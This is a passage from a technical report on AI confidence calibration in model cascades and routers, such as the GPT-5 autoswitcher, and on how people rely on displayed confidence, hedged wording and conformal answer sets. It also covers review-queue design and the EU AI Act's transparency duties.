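The models share fewer errors on questions with checkable answers. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. But even in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a second opinion from GPT-6 made almost no difference when Jev was fully confident. Jev gave 2,332 items a confidence of 1.00 and was wrong on about 50 of them. On all but two of these items, both models were right or both were wrong.

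In the worked example, the desk could raise its threshold and also send the 700 accepted tickets, including the 28 confident errors, to the slow model. If the slow model repeated 96% of those errors, it would correct about one, and the desk would pay for 700 extra calls. A check that uses different information is more promising, such as looking up the customer's current plan when both models would otherwise rely on the same old summary.

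Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on a yes/no question with two equally likely answers. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right 98.8% of the time. If the second model always repeated the first one's errors, the figure would still be 90%.

### Calibrating each stage

A slow model in a cascade receives only the cases that were difficult for the fast model, so its calibration on ordinary cases doesn't carry over. In the worked example, suppose the slow model would also be right on 96% of the 700 accepted tickets. It would then be right on 92.7% of all 1,000 tickets, and if it stated a confidence of 0.927 for every ticket, it would be perfectly calibrated over the full set. A program that accepts its answers at 0.90 would therefore accept all 300 that it gives in the cascade, but only 85%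 of those are right, so 45 would be errors.

The drop was larger in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. GPT-6 was right on 90.0% of all items, but only 75.0% of those that a threshold of 0.90 would have escalated. The desk therefore needs to measure the slow model's calibration on escalated tickets and the fast model's on accepted ones.

Replacing either model can change which cases each stage should handle. A new fast model may be uncertain about different tickets, in which case the slow model's old calibration no longer applies. A new slow model doesn't change which cases are escalated at the current threshold, but it can change the best threshold for the fast model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a selection rule applied to the same 96 labelled pairs gave thresholds for Jev from 0.5 to 0.9, depending only on the second-stage model. The threshold was 0.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol. On new pairs from JudgeBench, which had supplied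 only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs, that cascade was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

Two models' confidences are not on the same scale, so running both on a doubtful case and keeping the more confident answer is unreliable. *JEV-as-a-Judge* measured each model's error rate on answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

| Model | Errors on RewardBench (ordinary preferences) | Errors on JudgeBench (harder, objective questions) |
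|---|---|---|
| Jev | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% | 2.0% |

At the same stated confidence, Jev's answers were safer to accept on one set and GPT-6's were safer on the other. The models also produce their probabilities differently, since Jev returns them for each option and GPT-6 wrote them as text. Reasoning can inflate some kinds of confidence, as described earlier.

Suppose the fast model chooses billing for a ticket with 0.85 confidence, and the slow model chooses account access with 0.80. Among escalated tickets with known labels, the fast model might be right 62% of the time at 0.85, and the slow model 88% of the time at 0.80. The desk should then follow the slow model, even though its stated confidence is lower. To measure these accuracy rates, the desk has to run both models on the same labelled tickets, including some it would normally accept without escalating.

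### The GPT-5 router

In the systems described so far, the company that uses the models also sets the rules for switching between them. ChatGPT's users could not set the rules for the router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT ran on a group of models behind a router that switched to deeper reasoning when needed. Published accounts differed on which models the router chose between. OpenAI's documentation named a main model, a reasoning model, smaller versions of both, and a "pro" reasoning version, while VentureBeat listed regular, mini, nano and pro variants with an optional thinking mode.

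GPT-5's router failed on the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of the day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. People's judgments of the new model that day therefore partly reflected the router's failure. An ordinary outage produces an error message, but this kind of fault produces worse answers, which users can easily blame on the model.

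Altman also promised to change the router's decision boundary, the point at which it switched models. He said ChatGPT would show more clearly which model was answering and make it easier to turn on thinking manually. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported the same explanation of the fault. OpenAI let paying users return to GPT-4o, and within about a week they could also choose GPT-4.1 and o3 again, according to iAfrica.

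ChatGPT changed models because of usage limits as well as difficulty. The Decoder reported that Plus subscribers could send 100 messages every three hours, after which the system moved them to a smaller model until the limit reset. The same question could therefore go to different models before and after a user reached the limit. These accounts describe August 2025, and OpenAI has since moved to the GPT-6 family, so they are not a guide to how ChatGPT selects a mode now.

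Hidden switching between models makes any measurement of calibration temporary, because accuracy at a given stated confidence can change even when the models do not. Suppose an automatic mode sends 80% of requests to a fast model and 20% to a reasoning model, and both state a confidence of 0.90. If the fast model is right 85% of the time and the reasoning model 95%, the user sees 87% accuracy at that confidence. If the provider changes the split to 50/50, accuracy rises to 90%. If the router breaks and sends every request to the fast model, accuracy falls to 85%.

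### What a caller can fix and record

A program that calls a model through an API can usually avoid automatic selection by naming the model and, where the provider allows it, setting how much the model reasons. It should specify an exact version where one exists, as Wu and Lim did with "jev-1.13.0". Rao and Callison-Burch named a fixed version for only two of their models, and they warn that later requests using the other models' names may return different verdicts.

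Commercial routers can report which model they selected. Wang and colleagues recorded the selected model for every question on all six routers. Ibrahim and Zaki called Jev through the OpenRouter marketplace and recorded the exact model version and the company serving it for each call. A program that uses such a service can store the same details with each answer and calculate calibration separately for each model.

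A model's name doesn't determine how much it reasons, which company hosts it or what it costs. When Rao and Callison-Burch called a DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, the default amount of reasoning was undocumented. OpenRouter also sent two of their runs to different mixes of hosting companies and billed them at 1.34 and 1.70 times DeepSeek's own list price. A caller who needs stable behaviour should set the reasoning level explicitly and fix the host if the service permits it.

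When a provider reports the number of reasoning tokens, that number can help detect a change of mode. If a model that normally writes 800 reasoning tokens for a certain kind of ticket writes none, the mode has probably changed, even if the name in the response is the same. Response time and cost per request are rougher signs of a change.

For a cascade, the log should also contain the fast model's answer and confidence, the threshold applied and, if the program escalated the case, the slow model's answer and confidence. Without the fast model's answer, the company can't tell whether the slow model is correcting errors or repeating them. The company still needs the random audits described earlier to find confident errors among the accepted cases.

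Results can vary even when all the settings are fixed. Wu and Lim ran the same strong model twice on the same 100 tasks with the same prompts, and its successes rose from 88 to 91. In the second run, it failed six tasks it had completed before and completed nine it had failed. A company that sees a three-point change after its provider updates a router should repeat the test before concluding that the router caused it.

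## Telling people how uncertain the system is

A program with a cut-off of 0.75 treats every answer at 0.80 the same way, but a person who sees "80%" may accept the answer, check it, or ignore the number. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance. A display that reduces one can easily increase the other.

Even a perfectly calibrated number may not change what a person does. Suppose a new employee at the support desk would pick the right team for about half of the doubtful tickets. This employee does best to accept the model's choice whether it has a 60% or a 90% chance of being right. The number is more useful to an experienced colleague who would be right 75% of the time, because that colleague does best to accept the model's choice at 90% and overrule it at 60%.

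People also weigh an AI's advice against their confidence in their own answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They saw its answers but were right only 49.8% of the time. For each extra point of confidence in their own first answer, the odds that they would adopt a conflicting recommendation fell by about 42%.

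Some underreliance may be deliberate. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people judged 15 possible skin cancers with an AI that was right on 12 of them (80%). They averaged 53% alone and 67% with the AI, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. But on their own they had been right on 79% of the cancers and on fewer than half of the harmless cases. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm might accept more false alarms to avoid missing cancers, even if that lowered their overall accuracy.

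### A percentage or a track record

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several displays on the same task. They asked 272 people to use details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The others saw the answers of an AI that was right on 32 of the 40, and some of them also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer, or its accuracy on similar people. The researchers picked the cases so that the AI's confidence was suitably low on four of its eight errors and misleadingly high on the other four.

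The last three columns of the table give the odds that people followed the AI, relative to the group that saw only its answer.

| What people saw | Share right | AI right | AI wrong, low confidence | AI wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
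| Answer and record on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Showing people the AI's overall accuracy did not measurably improve their decisions. That makes sense, because the same "80%" appeared beside every answer, so it couldn't help them tell good answers from bad ones. It only made them follow the AI somewhat more often. The AI's confidence and its record on similar people varied from case to case, and people shown either one did significantly better than people working alone. Both groups got about 33 of the 40 cases right, one more than the AI itself.

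Both displays also made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and confident. The net effect was positive because the AI was both wrong and confident in only four of the 40 cases. With more such cases, the same displays could have done harm.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article on the same experiment, recommends that hospitals show the record on similar cases and calls it especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures don't really support this. In those cases, people followed the wrong answers less often with the record than with the confidence score, but the difference was not significant, and they still followed them more often with the record than with neither display.

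Behzad and colleagues produced the record by training a decision tree to sort people into groups for which the AI tended to be right or wrong. The display then showed the AI's accuracy for the person's group, such as 82.5%. A company that copies this should calculate the record on cases the model didn't train on. The AI in the experiment was right about 90% of its training cases but only 80% of new ones, so a record based on the training cases would have overstated its accuracy.

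Other evidence on showing people an AI's track record is mixed. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested descriptions of how an AI behaves on particular groups of cases. Where the descriptions raised accuracy, most of the gain came from people relying more on the AI for cases the descriptions didn't cover. Overall accuracy didn't change on a task with satellite images.

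In some studies, showing people an AI's confidence improves their decisions little or not at all. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that showing people an AI's prediction improved their decisions substantially, while adding its uncertainty produced a much smaller improvement that was barely significant (p = 0.049). *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but not the quality of their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

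Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, measured how an AI's misleading confidence affects the people it advises. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but by only 2 points when it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence.

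Fregosi and colleagues call these two groups of puzzles calibrated and miscalibrated, but they don't use the terms in the usual sense. A model that is calibrated in the usual sense is wrong on a tenth of the answers it gives at 90% confidence, and each of those wrong answers would count as miscalibrated here. The experiment shows how much people gain when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so ranking quality matters for human readers as well as for thresholds.

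Where the uncertainty appears can matter too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, possibly because they assumed someone had already checked the answer. Explaining what the uncertainty means may not help much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but an explanation of its uncertainty made no difference to their confidence.

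### What models know and what readers infer

Most people who use a chat model see no confidence score, so they judge its confidence from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well this works. In the university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers describes a disconnect between what the models know and what people think they know.

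The study used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. For each answer, it recorded the model's confidence from its token probabilities and had the model write an explanation. The 301 participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the recorded confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

| Model | AUROC of the model's own confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
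|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had fairly useful information about which answers were wrong, but hardly any of it reached the readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this, since Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone used to a chat model that is usually right would naturally guess too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUROC as easily, because AUROC doesn't depend on the average level of the readers' estimates.

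Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a short sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", but this difference could be due to chance.

In a further experiment, the explanations began with one of three phrases, roughly "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". Readers' estimates followed the phrases closely. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, to simulate a system whose wording reflects its confidence. The calibration and AUROC of the readers' estimates improved.

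The readers' own answers got no more accurate, however. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could now tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't have a better one, and the experiment didn't allow them to ask an expert.

The models in this experiment are old, and newer ones write differently. But the experiment mostly concerns how people read, and a newer model would not stop readers from taking length as a sign of reliability.

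### Turning probabilities into words

The simplest way to put a probability into words is to divide the scale into bands. A support desk might use "possibly" below 0.60, "probably" from 0.60 to 0.90, and "almost certainly" above that. An answer at 0.61 then gets the same word as one at 0.89, although it is more than three times as likely to be wrong.

Readers have to turn a word like "probably" back into a rough probability, and they do this differently. A clerk who takes it to mean about 65% will check an answer that a colleague, who takes it to mean 85%, lets through, though neither has misread the word. If the colleague then tells a manager that the ticket "should be billing", the manager has to guess how likely that is. Fregosi and colleagues point out that researchers disagree too, with some studies counting a confidence of 75% as high and others as medium.

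An organisation can reduce the problem by publishing the probability range each term stands for. The United Nations climate panel, for example, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. This works only if readers know the definition and the writer sticks to it, which a language model may not do. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) proposes measuring a model's actual confidence when it uses a given phrase, to see whether the phrase keeps the same meaning across contexts.

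Asking the model to state its confidence as a number can be worse than asking for it in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it rated its confidence on a numerical scale, where it nearly always chose the top rating. This result comes from one model, but it is a good reason to base a displayed percentage on tested probabilities rather than on a number the model writes.

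In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its output can make calibrated predictions. Whether a phrase meets this standard depends on how readers respond to it, so the same phrase can work for one audience but not another.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RALC, that tries to choose phrases on this basis. It first builds a dictionary of hedging phrases. A language model inserts each phrase into statements that nobody could check, and three other models, standing in for readers, rate how confident each statement sounds. The dictionary stores each phrase's average rating and how much its ratings vary.

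To rewrite an answer, the best-performing version of RALC works like this:

1. The model answers the question 20 times, and the software groups answers with the same meaning. If 16 agree, the starting confidence is 0.80.
2. Platt scaling, fitted on questions with known answers, corrects that number. Suppose it falls to 0.65.
3. The software looks up the 30 phrases whose average rating is closest to 0.65, and keeps the five whose spread of ratings also matches best.
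4. A language model rewrites the answer using those phrases as a guide.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models and three sets of questions. When they fitted the correction on questions from the same set, it reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on average. It also did better than telling the model to hedge or giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without any phrases.

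The main weakness is that no people took part in these tests. The same three small language models rated the phrases in the dictionary and then judged the rewritten answers, so a phrase they all misjudge would look like a success. Yeh and colleagues compared the three models' ratings with human ratings from an earlier study, but that doesn't show that people make better decisions with RALC's wording.

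In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) raise a more basic drawback of hedging, which is that hedged statements are hard to use. They explore the trade-off between certainty and detail. "The contract probably ends on 3 March" leaves a reader unsure whether to act, while "the contract ends in the first half of March" may be nearly certain and detailed enough for planning.

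### A set of plausible answers

A system can also show the set of all answers it rates as plausible. The conformal methods described earlier produce sets that contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, and the sets are larger when the model is more uncertain.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this in a preregistered trial with 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, named the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. On each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 always saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw conformal sets. The researchers matched the top-three and conformal sets so that both contained the right answer about equally often, between 92% and 98% of the time depending on the task.

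On all three tasks, people did better with conformal sets than with fixed sets of three answers. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed sets. The advantage probably comes mostly from the easy cases, where a conformal set often contains a single answer while the fixed set lists three. In a follow-up with somewhat larger conformal sets, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

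On the emotion task, however, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people shown either kind of set would have been right more often if they had seen that answer and accepted it. The same was true on the names task. People beat the model only on the photographs, where they did so even without help. The trial also had no group that saw a percentage, so it can't show whether a designer should use a set or a percentage.

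Sets leave out how likely each label is, which a reviewer may need to know. The double-charged customer's ticket might produce the set "billing or account access" whether the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.15 or 0.48 and 0.47. Calibrated probabilities let a reviewer weigh how harmful each mistake would be against how likely it is, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the best way for a person to use a set is underdefined. A set seems most useful when the reviewer has information the model lacks and needs a shortlist to apply it to.

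### Referring the case and designing the queue

The remaining option is to hide the model's answer and pass the case on to a reviewer. None of these experiments tested that in a real review queue, where the model has already removed the easy cases. But on calculation alone, hiding the answer is often the better choice, because the model is least accurate on the cases it refers.

Showing reviewers the model's answer can make them less accurate, because they may be drawn towards it, an effect called anchoring. At the support desk, the model was right on 45% of the tickets it scored at 0.60. Suppose a reviewer working alone would be right on 85 of 100 such tickets, whether or not the model was right. The model would be wrong on 55, and the reviewer alone would get about 47 of those right. If seeing the model's answer made the reviewer switch to it on a fifth of the 47, the reviewer would get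 about nine more tickets wrong. Seeing it could correct at most about seven mistakes, on tickets that the model got right and the reviewer alone would have got wrong.

People are less likely to follow wrong advice when it is labelled low-confidence. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, the odds that people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, rather than keeping it, were 0.46 when the advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. But people also rejected right advice much more often when its confidence was low.

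A sensible compromise is for the reviewer to answer first and see the model's choice only if the two disagree. The reviewer should start with the original message, the question and the definitions of the permitted answers, plus any facts the model didn't have, such as the customer's current plan. The screen can also show the reason for the referral, such as "two teams were close", which directs attention to the right problem without revealing the model's choice. Answering first takes more time, so a company may want to reserve it for cases where mistakes would be expensive. Fregosi and colleagues used this order for everyone, so their results don't show how much it helps.

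Hiding the model's answer from reviewers is much more important in audits. If reviewers see it and tend to agree with it, they will mark some wrong answers as right. The company will then overestimate the model's accuracy, and any threshold or recalibration it fits to those labels will have the same error.

Reviewers also have trouble staying attentive. Studies of visual search tasks, such as baggage screening, have long found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Someone reviewing an AI agent's commands may approve hundreds of harmless ones in a row and soon get into the habit of approving everything, because that is nearly always the right decision.

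A more cautious threshold can catch fewer unsafe commands if reviewers become less alert as referrals increase. Suppose 20 unsafe commands turn up in a week. With one threshold, the program refers 100 commands, of which 10 are unsafe, and an alert reviewer catches nine. With a stricter one, it refers 1,000, including all 20 unsafe ones. If the reviewer's catch rate drops to 40%, they catch only eight, despite reading ten times as many commands. The cost rule for thresholds can allow for a reviewer's errors, but here the error rate depends on the threshold.

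A company can measure how often reviewers catch bad cases by planting a few known ones in the queue, with a safeguard so that approving one has no effect. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the catch rate is roughly 70%, though so few cases leave a wide margin of error. Planting also raises the share of bad cases in the queue. The company has to leave the planted cases out of the accuracy figures because they don't come from ordinary traffic.

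### What the EU AI Act requires

For some uses, the law will determine part of what people are told. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. A system that routes support tickets would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 13 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. These must state the expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and help the deployer interpret the output. The provider must also describe the arrangements for human oversight. Article 14 mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output.

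The Act doesn't prescribe a calibration test, so a provider could report 95% accuracy without saying how well calibrated its confidence scores are. A deployer would probably struggle to interpret the scores without that information. Behzad and colleagues' results also give a reason not to pass the overall accuracy figure straight to reviewers, since it was the one piece of information that didn't help.

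None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The National Law Review reports that this regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October, also shows the law taking full effect in 2028.

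Deployers will have to tell job applicants and other people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. That duty does not entitle those people to be told the system's confidence.

### Whether to show confidence at all

The company Unless, which sells AI tools to regulated businesses, argues in *Confidence percentages are theater* (2026) that most displayed percentages have never been compared with anything. A green bar beside an answer looks like a measurement, but it isn't one unless someone has scored the system on questions with known answers. Instead of percentages, the company prefers to show the source of each answer and keep a record of how the system reached it, and it sells tools that do this.

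The article concedes that a measured score is useful. It advises buyers to ask which questions the vendor used to test the score, how often the vendor repeats the test, and what happens to the score when the underlying content changes.

The experiments suggest a stronger objection to showing a confidence number, which is that even a measured one leads people to accept the system's confident errors. But hiding the number doesn't stop people from judging how reliable an answer is. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers saw no number and judged by the answer's wording and length. A source link helps only readers who open it, so it can't warn those who have no time to check every answer.

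A company can also use the confidence score only for routing, and show reviewers how often the model has been right at that score. For a ticket scored at 0.80, the support desk can show "Right on 21 of the last 30 tickets with this score" instead of "80% confident". This is more accurate, and it lets the reviewer see that the figure is based on only 30 tickets.
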